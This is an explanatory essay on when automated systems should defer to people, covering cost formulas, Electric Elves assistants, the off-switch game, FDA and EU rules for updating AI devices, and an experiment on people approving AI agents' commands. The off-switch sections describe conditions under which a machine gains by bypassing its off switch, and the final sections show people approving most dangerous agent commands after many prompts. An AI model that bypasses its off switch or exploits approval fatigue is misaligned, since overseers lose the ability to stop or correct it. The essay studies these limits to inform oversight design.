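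Elkhatib and Elhabbash leave open when to ask a person and how much to ask, which partly depends on that person's expertise and state of mind. Boltz, Getir Yaman and colleagues, including de Lemos, would rather not ask people most of the questions. In *Human empowerment in self-adaptive socio-technical systems* (2024), they propose a boundary between what a system decides alone and what people can negotiate with it. In their example, a hospital robot helps decide the order in which emergency patients see a doctor. A patient could tell a program under their own control that they would give up their place to an elderly person, and a second program would check the law and negotiate with the hospital's system. A neutral auditor would check that all the parts behave as they should.

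People could then influence the system without having to approve each change. The proposal is a vision that nobody has yet tried in a hospital. It also depends on who can move the boundary. If the hospital's system could move it as part of an ordinary adaptation, patients might lose their say without anyone having decided to take it away.

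## Calculating when a system should ask first

Asking a person takes time, and the answer may be no better than the machine's own. A designer can decide whether the machine should act or ask by comparing the benefits and drawbacks of each.

Suppose a pallet in the warehouse has a torn label, and the vehicle must work out which of two lorries the pallet belongs on. Its software picks the right lorry with probability p, and a worker who looks at a photo of the label does so with probability q. The company gains B from a correct delivery and loses L from a wrong one. Asking the worker costs c, which covers the delay and the interruption.

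If the vehicle decides alone, the average result is pB − (1 − p)L. If it asks, the average result is qB − (1 − q)L − c. Subtracting the first from the second gives (q − p)B + (q − p)L − c, so asking pays when

(q − p)(B + L) > c

The formula adds B and L because turning a wrong decision into a right one avoids the loss and also earns the gain.

Let p be 0.95, q 0.99, B €1, L €9 and c €0.10. Acting alone then earns 0.95 − 0.45 = €0.50 per pallet on average, and asking earns 0.99 − 0.09 − 0.10 = €0.80. If the worker is right only 96 per cent of the time, asking earns 0.96 − 0.36 − 0.10 = €0.50, the same as acting alone. The company therefore needs to measure how accurately its workers answer such questions. If they approve whatever the vehicle suggests, q equals p and asking earns €0.10 less per pallet than acting alone.

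*Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2002) describes several earlier rules for handing a decision to a person. One compared the expected value of asking with that of acting, as the inequality does. Another made the machine ask whenever it was uncertain, and a third whenever a mistake could do serious harm. The last two leave out q, which matters because a vehicle that can't read a label gains nothing by asking someone who can't read it either.

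The inequality also leaves out the option of doing nothing. If p is below 0.9 in this example, acting without asking loses money on average, and leaving the pallet where it is may be the best choice.

Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, use similar reasoning to choose what share of an agent's actions people should review. They assume that reviewers catch every error, which makes q equal to 1. If errors never spread, the best policy is to review everything when the expected harm from an unreviewed action exceeds the cost of a review, and nothing otherwise. But one unreviewed error can lead to others. With a share a of actions unreviewed, review cost c and expected harm h, they put the average cost per action at

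c(1 − a) + ha(1 + βa)

where β sets how strongly errors spread. If β is 1.5 and h is 30 per cent of c, the cheapest policy leaves 78 per cent of actions unreviewed. If h is 80 per cent of c, it leaves only 8 per cent unreviewed. Darapaneni and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has estimated these quantities for a real agent, so the model shows how the costs interact but can't yet tell a company how much to review.

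### When nobody answers

Scerri and colleagues built Electric Elves, a set of software assistants that ten people in a research group at the University of Southern California used heavily in the second half of 2000. Each person's assistant, called Friday, could reschedule meetings, volunteer its user for a presentation and order lunch. The researchers could not assume that a user would answer Friday's questions in time.

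The hardest thing for Friday to judge was whether its user would reach a meeting on time. The user could usually judge this better but might be away from a computer. The first version of Friday learned from its user's past choices when to ask. After asking, it waited indefinitely for an answer, which left the other people sitting in the meeting room, not knowing whether to start.

The researchers then let Friday decide on its own whenever its user did not reply within five minutes. One assistant cancelled the group's weekly research meeting when the time ran out, and another volunteered Tambe for a presentation he was unwilling to give. Friday's learned rules also led one assistant to wrongly cancel a meeting with the division director and another to postpone a meeting almost 50 times, five minutes at a time.

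A single handover failed because it left the decision with someone who might never reply. When a fixed five-minute deadline passed, the decision returned to the machine, which had no more information than before. Five minutes was also too short for many questions. Users took about five minutes on average to answer at their desks, an hour on a handheld device, and two days to decide whether to give a presentation. If the chance of a reply is the same every minute, as Scerri and colleagues assumed, 63 per cent of desk users would answer within five minutes, but only 8 per cent of handheld users would.

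Their solution was a transfer-of-control strategy, a planned sequence in which control can pass back and forth. They write "H(5)A" for asking the human, waiting five minutes and then letting the agent decide. The letter D stands for a change that allows more time, such as postponing the meeting. In HDHA, Friday asks, postpones the meeting, asks again and then decides alone.

To value a strategy, they start with each moment at which a decision might come. They subtract a penalty for the wait from the decision's expected quality, then multiply the result by the probability that the decision comes at that moment. The strategy's value is the sum of these products, minus a penalty for any postponement.

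| Situation | Decide at once | Ask and wait | Ask, then decide | Ask, postpone, then decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small meeting, user in the office | 14.8 | −277 | 41.9 | 42.05 |
| Large meeting, user away from the department | 14.6 | −2 × 10¹⁷ | 14.6 | 7.7 |

The absurdly large loss comes from assuming that the penalty for waiting grows exponentially. The ranking of the strategies is more informative than the size of the loss. Asking first helps a lot when the user is nearby, but not at all when the user is unlikely to answer before a roomful of people gets impatient.

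Friday should take a decision back once the expected harm from further waiting exceeds the advantage of the user's judgement over its own. If the harm from waiting rises at a steady rate and the chance of a reply stays constant, the best strategy can be to wait indefinitely. Postponing helps most when the chance of a reply is moderate, because extra time doesn't help if the user is about to answer or never will.

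The new version chose its strategies by this kind of calculation. Over seven months the assistants monitored nearly 700 meetings without repeating any of the four serious mistakes. This is encouraging, but the researchers were among the users and had no comparison group. Some people also started arriving a minute or two early so that their assistant wouldn't postpone the meeting.

*Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (2026) suggests using such strategies for today's AI agents. The models would have to include what an agent has permission to do, whether anyone can undo its actions, and how uncertain its tools' results are.

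### Whether the person is able to help

An operator who answers at once may still be too tired or too poorly trained to do the job well. In *Reasoning about Human Participation in Self-Adaptive Systems*, Cámara, Moreno and Garlan (2015) distinguish between an operator's opportunity, willingness and capability to do a task. They apply this distinction to software that collects sensor readings from wind and solar power plants.

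When new sensors join a full network, the software can switch on a spare computer by itself, which lets it handle 80 more requests per second. It can instead ask an operator to set one up, which takes longer but raises the gain to 150 because the operator can also move existing sensors between computers.

Opportunity is a yes-or-no condition that requires an operator to be on site and not busy. Willingness falls as the operator's stress rises from 0 to 10, and capability depends on training, scored from 0 to 1. The model multiplies willingness by capability to get the chance that the operator succeeds. At a stress level of 2 and a training score of 0.6, for example, the chance is 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48. The model heavily penalizes training scores below 0.4.

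Cámara and colleagues calculated whether the software should act alone or ask the operator for many combinations of stress and training. Asking was better in about 45 per cent of them, but never when training was below 0.4. The average score was 112.75 if the software always acted alone, 114.66 if it always asked, and 118.17 if it chose the better option each time.

Choosing between acting alone and asking in each situation is therefore 4.8 per cent better than always acting alone and 3.1 per cent better than always asking. The paper reports improvements of nearly 8 per cent, but it calculates them by averaging the gap between the better and the worse option in each situation, and no company would pick the worse option every time.

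No real operators took part, and the curves that link stress and training to success are assumptions. The model is mainly useful for showing that q varies with the operator and the situation. In a later book chapter, *Evaluating Trade-Offs of Human Involvement in Self-Adaptive Systems*, Cámara, Garlan and colleagues argue that a system should adapt how it involves its operators to their training, attention and ability. A warehouse that followed this advice would need to monitor its workers' stress, and they might object.

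### Several agents and one person

The burden of asking also depends on who else is waiting for an answer. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) gives an example in which two coding agents need answers from the same person. One needs to know which time zone defines a business day in a sales report, and the other needs to know whether customers may combine a coupon with a loyalty discount. Answering one agent delays the answer to the other.

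Each agent can also search old records for the answer, though each failed search makes the next less likely to succeed. Suppose there is an even chance that the records contain the answer, and an even chance that any one search finds it if they do. The first search has a 25 per cent chance of success. If it fails, the second has a 17 per cent chance, and if that fails too, the third has a 10 per cent chance.

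An agent with other work to do may benefit from asking early, because it can keep working while it waits for an answer. It can also keep searching and withdraw the question if it finds the answer itself. Wang and colleagues prove that no policy based on each agent's situation alone is always best. Their method estimates how much the tasks in each pair would delay each other. In 864 simulated cases, it cut costs by an average of 18 to 31 per cent compared with three common rules for when to ask. They assume that every answer is correct, so the savings come from better timing. A company whose staff often answer wrongly should expect smaller savings.

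### The off-switch game

The calculations so far assume a known measure of gains and losses. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) considers a machine that is designed to do what is best for its user but is uncertain what that is. It can act without giving the user a chance to stop it, announce the action and wait, or switch itself off. If it waits, the user can let it go ahead or switch it off.

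Switching off is worth 0, and the action is worth U. The user knows U, while the machine has only probabilities for it. A rational user allows the action if U is positive and stops it if U is negative. Waiting for the user's decision therefore keeps all the gains and replaces all the losses with 0. It is never worse than acting immediately or switching off, and it is strictly better than both if the machine's probabilities allow for both positive and negative values of U.

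With the earlier figures, U is €1 with probability 0.95 and −€9 with probability 0.05. On average, acting earns €0.50, switching off earns nothing, and waiting for a rational user earns €0.95.

Suppose the user makes the right choice with probability r, whether the action is good or bad. Waiting then earns 0.95r − 0.45(1 − r), which exceeds €0.50 if r is above about 0.68. A machine that is right 95 per cent of the time can therefore gain by deferring to someone who is right only 70 per cent of the time.

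The apparent contradiction with the first inequality comes from the user's different role. The worker with the torn label took over the whole decision, but this user can only veto an action. A mistaken veto loses €1 and a correct one saves €9, so consulting the user is worthwhile even if their judgment is mediocre.

A machine should not defer to a user whose judgment is poor enough. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not show the child a big red off switch. They also find that a machine that is certain of its user's wishes has a reason to defer only if the user is perfectly rational. Designers can't fix this by making the machine as uncertain as possible, because a machine with no idea what its user wants is of little use.

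### Assumptions and replies

The game has one round, and the machine and the user share the same goal. Asking carries no penalty, the user knows what the action is worth, and the machine gets new information only from the user's choice. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a machine with another source of information might disable its off switch, learn more and then decide for itself.

Some of their results also assume particular probability curves for the machine's beliefs and the user's mistakes. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) removes this assumption. In its version, the choice depends essentially on how confident the machine is in its own decision and in the user's.

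*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) summarises later work that relaxes other assumptions, including Freedman and Gleave's finding that the main results hold only if asking is free. If asking costs €0.10 in the example above, the user must be right at least 75 per cent of the time, instead of 68 per cent.

Garber and colleagues themselves question whether the user knows enough. In their example, a user wants to delete some files. Only the user knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the machine knows which version the program it has obtained is written for. All four combinations are equally likely.

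| | Program for 1.0 | Program for 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Computer runs 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

Not running the program has a value of 0. If the machine always asks, the user does best by allowing the program only on version 2.0, for an average value of (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. The machine does better if it runs the old program without asking and asks only about the new one, for an average value of (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75. So even a machine that shares the goals of a perfectly rational user can have a reason to bypass the off switch.

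The machine can solve the problem in this case by including which program it has when it asks. The user can then approve the two good combinations and refuse the two bad ones, for an average payoff of (3 + 5)/4 = 2. Garber and colleagues prove that a machine can always defer without loss if it can pass on everything it has observed. They also find that partial communication can make the machine defer less often, so giving the user a little more information doesn't guarantee more human control.

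Other papers change the game. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) has the machine learn its user's preferences from data and allows for users who reason imperfectly or can't compare their options. *The Oversight Game* (2025) extends the choice between acting and asking over many steps. The machine defers because it has learned that deferring earns more reward when risks are high, rather than because its designers built in uncertainty about the user's wishes, as in the original game. Its deference is therefore only as reliable as the rewards it learned from.

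### A machine that supplies its own probability

The value of p in the inequality often comes from the machine itself. In the protocol that *A2H* (2026) proposes for communication between agents and people, an agent contacts a person when its confidence in its next action falls below a set threshold. This method fails when the agent is confident but wrong, because it then acts without asking.

Suppose the vehicle reports a p of 0.99 when the true figure is 0.95. Asking a worker who is also right 99 per cent of the time then appears to gain nothing, so the vehicle acts alone and forgoes an average of €0.30 per pallet. Nobody notices at the time, because the mistake is a failure to ask. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues similarly warn that an overconfident agent will be hard to correct.

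The company could instead estimate p from the vehicle's past decisions, but detecting small differences takes a lot of data. To distinguish 95 per cent accuracy from 96 per cent with reasonable confidence, it would need about 3,400 decisions by the vehicle and as many by workers. It would also learn little from such records about unusual cases, where the vehicle is most likely to need help. It could learn more by sending workers a random sample of the labels the vehicle assigns with high confidence.

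### Losses without a price

In the inequality, L multiplies the difference between q and p, so a large possible loss favours asking only if the worker is more accurate than the vehicle. If the worker is right 94 per cent of the time and the vehicle 95 per cent, raising L from €9 to €9 million strengthens the case for letting the vehicle decide.

Many designers nevertheless want a person to approve anything irreversible. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends always requiring approval for deleting files, sending emails and making purchases. *A2H* also flags irreversible actions for approval, separately from its confidence test. Such a rule makes sense when p is unreliable, because the agent has to ask whatever the value of p. But if an agent sends hundreds of routine emails a day, approving them all takes a lot of time, and the person doing it may stop reading them.

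A death or a destroyed archive is also hard to price, and whoever chooses L can largely decide how often the machine asks. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) proposes a limit on the probability of severe loss, which no expected benefit can outweigh. Somebody still has to choose the limit, but they don't have to put a monetary value on an injury. Suppose the pallet holds a chemical that would be dangerous on the wrong lorry, and the company tolerates at most one such error in 1,000. Neither the vehicle at 95 per cent nor the worker at 99 per cent is accurate enough, so the pallet has to stay where it is until somebody identifies it more reliably. A system that could only choose between acting and asking would not have had this option.

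### A right to decide

Sometimes a system should ask first because people have a right to be asked, even if asking won't make the decision more accurate. A surgeon may predict better than a patient whether an operation will help, but the patient can still refuse it. De Lemos's "point of no return", where human involvement seems to do more harm than good, concerns results, so reaching it would not show that people had lost the right to be asked.

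Darapaneni and colleagues build this into their model as a legal constraint. Citing Article 22 of the EU's data protection law, they set the permitted autonomy to zero for some decisions with legal effects on a person, regardless of what review costs. Article 22 has exceptions, including one for explicit consent. *Proactive Service Agents* similarly argues that a lack of authorisation can't be treated as a cost that a large enough benefit outweighs.

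Users of Electric Elves could set their own limits on their assistants. Some forbade them to move meetings to lunchtime, and a user could also forbid an assistant to act alone just before a meeting. The software then looked for the best strategy within these limits. Scerri and colleagues allowed these limits partly because users often knew more than the designers about their own habits, but users could also set one simply because they wanted lunch free, without having to prove that this was efficient.

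*Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* likewise argues that modern agents should respect a user's chosen limits even as they gain autonomy. The inequality can justify asking more often than an agent's permissions require, but not less often, even if the agent has correctly calculated that the answer won't improve the result.

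## Approving a range of changes in advance

A company that expects to keep changing a product can ask its regulator for advance authorisation, in which the regulator approves a description of future changes so that the company doesn't have to ask about each one. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does this for medical devices that use AI, through what it calls a predetermined change control plan.

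FDA normally evaluates a device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely the same, as the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* explains. A significant change needs a new submission. This works better for a hip implant than for software that could improve each month with data from new patients, because the software's maker must either keep applying or keep selling an outdated version. FDA proposed change control plans in 2019, and a December 2022 law gave them a firm legal basis. The agency's detailed advice, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), recommends that a plan have three parts, as does the current edition (2025).

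### What goes into a plan

A plan begins with a list of the intended changes, which FDA wants to be few, specific and possible for the maker to test. The maker might retrain the software on more images, let it accept images from other scanners, or improve it for a group of patients with too little data. A goal such as "make it more accurate" would be too vague. For each change, the maker also states how often to expect updates, whether a person or the software itself will make them, and whether every device will get the same version.

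The longest part, the method for making and testing the changes, covers how the maker will collect data, retrain the software, evaluate the result and deliver the update. The test data must be separate from the training data and should generally come from different hospitals. The maker sets the pass marks in advance and compares each new version with both the original device and the most recent version. The maker also explains how it will tell users about the update and monitor the device afterwards.

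The plan ends with an impact assessment, which sets out the benefits and risks of each change and how the maker will control the risks. It must also cover how one change affects another and what happens if the maker carries out all of them.

FDA reviews the plan together with the device. After that, the maker can release any change that is on the list and has passed the agreed tests, and need only record it in its own files. If a change fails a test and the maker can't resolve the failure, the maker records the failure and doesn't release the change. A maker that departs from its plan risks legal action, including seizure of the product.

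### What needs a new submission

Changes to the device's intended use fall outside a plan. FDA illustrates this and other limits with hypothetical devices, including one that helps doctors assess skin lesions. That device's plan allows new smartphones whose cameras meet a minimum specification, but not a thermal camera or a version that gives its analysis directly to patients.

An unexpected improvement can also require a new submission. In another of FDA's examples, the maker of an intensive-care monitor retrains it to detect patients who are becoming unstable, and finds that the new version can predict instability before it begins. The maker has no approved method for testing predictions, so it must make a new submission to FDA before offering this as a feature.

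A listed change still needs a new submission in most cases if the maker tests it differently than it promised. A change to the plan itself generally needs one too. Changes so minor that they never needed a submission don't belong in a plan.

### Retuning an alarm

Suppose a device reads chest X-rays to check whether a feeding tube is in the right place. (FDA's guidance has a similar example, but the numbers here are invented.) The software gives each image a score from 0 to 100 and raises an alarm at 60 or above. A higher threshold would give fewer false alarms but miss more misplaced tubes. The maker tests the software on 400 X-rays with misplaced tubes and 1,600 with correctly placed ones. The software detects 380 of the misplaced tubes, or 95 per cent, and gives 160 false alarms.

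The FDA authorises a plan under which the maker may set the threshold anywhere from 50 to 70 for all hospitals. Any new version must detect at least 376 of the misplaced tubes (94 per cent) and give no more than 160 false alarms.

| Proposed change | Misplaced tubes detected | False alarms | Result | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raise the threshold to 62 | 378 | 128 | Passes | The maker, which may release it |
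| Raise it to 66 | 368 | 96 | Fails: too many missed tubes | The maker, which must not release it |
| Lower it to 57 | 384 | 192 | Fails: too many false alarms | The maker, which must not release it |
| Retrain the software and raise the threshold to 74 | 382 | 112 | Outside the range | FDA, after a new submission |
| Raise it to 62, but use a different way of establishing where the tubes really are | 379 | 130 | Departs from the method | FDA, most likely after a new submission |
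| Also detect collapsed lungs | Not relevant | Not relevant | New function | FDA, after a new submission |

The version with a threshold of 74 is better than the original on both measures, but the maker still has to submit it to FDA. The version with a threshold of 57 may also be better for patients, even with 32 more false alarms, because it detects four more misplaced tubes and a feeding tube in a lung can kill. The maker can't choose that tradeoff on its own because FDA agreed to a different one.

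Small differences between these results also need careful interpretation. A device that detects 378 of 400 misplaced tubes (94.5 per cent) in a test might detect only 92 per cent in general. A real plan would therefore use statistical tests with an agreed margin rather than simple counts.

The maker runs the tests and judges the results, so FDA's authority over each update depends on the honesty and competence of the maker's staff. Hospitals have less say, because FDA wants the maker to tell them about updates that affect how they use the device but doesn't require their consent before release.

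### A device that learns on site

Under the plan above, the maker tests one new threshold and sends it to every hospital. A different plan could let each device adjust its own threshold within the same range, based on the X-rays it processes. This would be self-adaptation within approved limits, as when the safety officer approved a range of braking distances for the warehouse vehicle.

FDA says it will consider plans for automatic changes and for changes that differ between hospitals or patients. It regards automatic changes as more complex, suggests clear limits on them, and advises makers to discuss them with the agency early. When FDA published its advice in December 2024, Healthcare Dive reported that the AI devices then on the market were "locked", meaning they could not change by themselves.

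The main difficulty with learning on site is getting enough evidence. One hospital might see only 12 misplaced tubes in a month. A device that had drifted so far that it detected only 85 per cent of misplaced tubes would still have a 44 per cent chance of detecting at least 11 of those 12, which looks like a good result. Testing the device on the maker's 400 cases would reveal such a decline almost at once.

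The device also needs accurate records of which tubes were misplaced. If doctors look less carefully at X-rays that raise no alarm, they will miss some of the misplaced tubes that the device missed, and the device will count those errors as correct results. In a safer design, each device would calculate a threshold for its hospital, and the maker would test that threshold on a larger set of X-rays before it takes effect.

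### An update to a lung scan reader

Fibresolve, a device made by the American company IMVARIA, reads CT scans to help diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. The FDA authorised it in 2024 together with a plan for later changes. IMVARIA has since used the plan to add a second AI model that also considers the patient's age, sex and lung capacity. In *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues (2026), most of whom work for IMVARIA, compared the two versions on the same 300 patients.

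The new version had to meet the original device's targets of more than 30 per cent sensitivity (the share of patients with the disease that it detects) and more than 80 per cent specificity (the share of patients without the disease that it correctly clears). It also had to be no more than 10 percentage points worse than the original on either measure, after allowing for chance. The update passed, with sensitivity rising from 41.0 to 44.6 per cent and specificity from 86.6 to 88.0 per cent.

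The two versions disagreed about ten patients. The published percentages imply that the new version was right about eight of them and the old version about two. This result is encouraging but could be luck, and Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues don't claim a statistically significant improvement. Both versions detected only 11.8 per cent of cases among patients whose lung capacity was still good.

A margin of 10 points is large when the original sensitivity is only 41 per cent. If the company used that margin alone and compared each version with the one before, a few updates could make the device nearly useless. The fixed targets and the comparison with the original version prevent this.

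### How many plans exist

Few AI devices have a predetermined change control plan. Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues (2026) identified 794 AI devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025, of which 43 (5.4 per cent) had one (*Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans*). The researchers could not say what was keeping manufacturers from using the plans, according to Eglovitch (2026) in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*.

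Other counts are higher. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* found plans for 28 of 168 devices authorised in 2024 alone. *Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices*, a review of records up to April 2026, found 34 radiology AI devices with plans, 22 of them cleared in 2025. Those 22 and the 28 from 2024 total 50, more than Dabek and colleagues found in three years, so the studies can't all be counting the same thing. FDA's records may explain part of the difference, since its database and the device's public summary didn't match for nine of the 34 radiology devices. All these counts are small compared with the 1,614 AI device authorisations that *Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* lists up to June 2026.

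Outsiders may also struggle to learn what a plan permits. Dabek and colleagues looked for public reporting of the list of changes, the method, the impact assessment and the arrangements for telling users, and found all four for only 72 per cent of the plans they examined. The radiology review found that public summaries left out continuous monitoring and the amount of drift that would trigger retraining. A hospital that wants to know when its device will next change may have to ask the maker.

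### Substantial modification in the EU

The EU's AI Act defines an AI system as one designed to operate with "varying levels of autonomy" that "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment". The word "may" means that software that never changes after its release can still be an AI system. The Act mentions levels of autonomy but has no scale for them. Its strictest rules for products on the market apply to "high-risk" systems, a category that depends mainly on what a system is for.

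A high-risk system must pass a conformity assessment, which checks it against the Act's requirements, before it goes on the market. It needs another after a "substantial modification", which is a change that the provider did not plan for in the first assessment and that either affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. *Update Opacity* (2026) gives the example of a system that used to support a decision and now makes it automatically. Increasing a system's autonomy can therefore be a substantial modification even if the underlying model stays the same.

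The Act makes an exception for systems that continue to learn. A change doesn't count as substantial if the provider determined it in advance and described it in the technical documentation for the first assessment. This exception resembles an FDA plan but is much less detailed. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* notes that the Act doesn't specify how precisely a provider must define the range. One provider might list a threshold of 50 to 70, while another might write that its system "will adapt to local conditions", which would exempt almost any change.

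The two systems also differ in who approves the range. FDA reviews every plan itself. In the EU, an independent body usually assesses AI in the riskier medical devices, but for most other high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, the provider assesses its own system. The same company can then define the range, approve it and decide whether a change falls within it, though an authority can still intervene later.

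These rules don't apply yet because a 2026 amendment postponed them. The amendment came into force on 27 July, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. For high-risk uses that the Act lists, including hiring and credit scoring, the start date moves from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws, such as medical devices, it moves from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a guide from a Slovenian regulator, confirms both new dates.

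Until then, medical device makers follow the existing device rules, under which an update may require a new assessment. Many therefore sell a fixed model, according to *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation*. The reform would add change control plans to the device rules. Other countries may follow, since the International Medical Device Regulators Forum published shared principles for such plans in August 2026 (RAPS, *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs*).

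### Cars and aircraft

UN Regulation No. 156, which came into force in 2021, covers software updates for vehicles in the countries that apply it. An authority first checks how the manufacturer manages updates and issues a certificate that lasts up to three years. Before each release, the manufacturer must work out whether the update affects anything covered by the vehicle's approval. A new colour scheme for the music player would not affect anything covered. If an update changes the brakes in a way that affects their approval, the manufacturer must have that approval extended before releasing the update.

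The authority has therefore approved the company's procedure in advance, but not a range of future braking behaviour. This gives the manufacturer less freedom over safety-related changes than an FDA plan does. In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles, so no authority approves an update beforehand, though the road safety regulator can order a recall.

A car that taught itself new braking behaviour on the road would fit badly into the UN system. Each car has to match an approved type, and inspectors identify its approved software by a number. They could no longer tell from that number how a particular car brakes. Manufacturers can still learn from cars in use by collecting data, training a new version centrally and treating it as an ordinary update.

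Ordinary cars adapt on the road in a narrow way. An engine controller gradually corrects the fuel mixture as parts wear, and turns on a warning light if the correction reaches a preset limit. This works because only one number changes, a sensor measures the effect within seconds, and the limit is fixed. Few of these conditions hold for a system that learns how to avoid pedestrians.

Aviation regulators have also been cautious. In 2024 the European Union Aviation Safety Agency published guidance on machine learning that covered only models that developers freeze before approval, and left learning in flight for later. The US Federal Aviation Administration's roadmap of the same year distinguished "learned" AI, which stays fixed in service, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing. NASA showed that learning in flight is technically possible in the 2000s, when it flew a modified F-15 whose neural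 network adjusted the controls after simulated damage. Those flights used a research aircraft and a test pilot, which are very different conditions from passenger service.

### Changes nobody foresaw

Advance authorisation lets people control the range of changes without approving each one. This is reasonable when the maker can describe the changes beforehand, as with a threshold that may move from 50 to 70. Setting a range is much harder when the system will learn something nobody has thought of yet, though people often let a system learn for that reason.

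Generative AI makes the problem worse, because a device that uses it can produce too many different outputs for anyone to list. FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on these devices in August. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports FDA's idea of grading risk by how independently a device acts and how serious a wrong output would be. According to *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026), FDA also suggests that makers could repeat a device's performance tests after modifying it. This would help only with the kinds of failure that the tests cover.

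A plan describes how the maker will test future versions, but not how often they are likely to fail. *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* (2026) points out that neither FDA nor the AI Act explicitly calls for such a rate. The rate would be useful because a maker that tries many versions will sometimes pass a bad one by luck. If each of ten unacceptable versions had an independent 5 per cent chance of passing, the chance that at least one passed would be about 40 per cent. FDA also lets a maker repeat a failed test if the maker finds that the cause was unrelated to the plan. That is fair if a file was corrupted, but it gives a maker under commercial pressure a reason to look for such causes.

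### Harm from many small changes

If the maker of the feeding-tube device compared each version only with the previous one and accepted a loss of one percentage point each time, ten updates could lower detection from 95 to 85 per cent without any version failing a test. The FDA's advice to compare each version with the original as well would prevent this, and so would the fixed minimum of 94 per cent.

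A minimum for the whole test set can still hide harm to a small group. Suppose 20 of the 400 misplaced tubes are in children, and the original device detects 19 of these. Each of four updates then misses one more child's tube and detects one more adult's. The total stays at 380, so every update passes, but detection in children falls from 95 to 75 per cent. FDA asks makers how they will notice changes in particular groups of patients. With only 20 cases, though, the loss of one looks like chance, so the maker would have to add up the losses over several updates to see the pattern.

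Test data also goes out of date as hospitals buy new scanners and treat different patients. The old test set measures performance on past patients, but if the maker switches to a new one, it can no longer compare the results with the old scores. It can avoid this by running the original version on the new data too, which means keeping that version working for as long as the plan is in use.

Many devices reach the US market because their makers show they are equivalent to an existing device. The law puts some limit on drift between products by requiring makers to compare against the version FDA reviewed, not one changed later under a plan. Once FDA clears a later submission that includes those changes, however, the changed version can become the standard for comparison. FDA looks at how that version performs but doesn't intend to review again whether each change made under the plan was adequate.

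A plan could deal with this by limiting total change. For example, the maker might have to return to FDA once the current version gave different results from the original for more than 5 per cent of X-rays, even if its average results were no worse. The two versions of Fibresolve gave different results for 3.3 per cent of patients after a single update, so with a 5 per cent limit, a person would soon be involved in the decision again.

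## How well people approve a machine's actions

Bringing a person back into a decision helps only if that person notices when something is wrong. Many AI agents ask the user for permission before they run a command or change a file, which is level 5 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale. The user can refuse any of these actions, but people catch few harmful ones when prompts come often and nearly all the actions are harmless.

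### Attention before AI agents

Psychologists studied this problem in pilots, radiologists and baggage screeners long before AI agents existed. Taken together, eighteen experiments, most from the 1990s and 2000s, showed that people performed better with more automation while the machine worked, but worse when it failed and they had to take over. The harm seemed most likely once the machine went beyond analysing information to selecting actions. An approval prompt comes after that point, because the agent has already chosen the command that the prompt shows.

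People also tend to accept a machine's suggestion even when they have evidence against it, which psychologists call automation bias. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent among inexperienced readers and from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent among very experienced ones.

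Rare problems are especially easy to miss. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* cites an artificial baggage-screening task in which the share of targets that people missed rose fourfold when researchers cut the share of bags containing a target from 50 to 1 per cent. One reason is that people get used to answering "nothing there" and start answering too quickly. Training doesn't prevent this effect, which *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* also reports in radiologists and airport security officers. The user of a fairly reliable agent faces both problems, since the machine is usually right and its harmful suggestions are rare.

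### One dangerous command among routine ones

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports an experiment in which 1,053 paid professional testers did coding work with Claude Code in an environment built for the study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one routine permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no damage, because only the text had changed.

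Only 143 testers (13.6 per cent) refused the command. About 17 per cent refused early in a session, but only about 5 per cent did after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic gave the same commands to its automated check, which can stop an agent's action without asking anyone. The check blocked 937 of them (89 per cent), and its blocking rate didn't change with the length of the session.

Anthropic reports that the check blocked 800 commands that a person had approved and allowed 6 that people refused. The other two numbers in this table can be calculated from the totals.

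| | Person refused | Person approved |
|---|---|---|
| Check blocked | 137 | 800 |
| Check allowed | 6 | 110 |

People refused 15 per cent of the commands that the check blocked, but only 5 per cent of those it missed. These results do not support the idea that a person is a good backup who will notice dangers the check misses, though six cases are too few to prove much.

The fall from 17 to 5 per cent looks like the result of fatigue or habit. But the testers who got through more than 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start, which could explain part of the fall.

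### Approval rates in ordinary use

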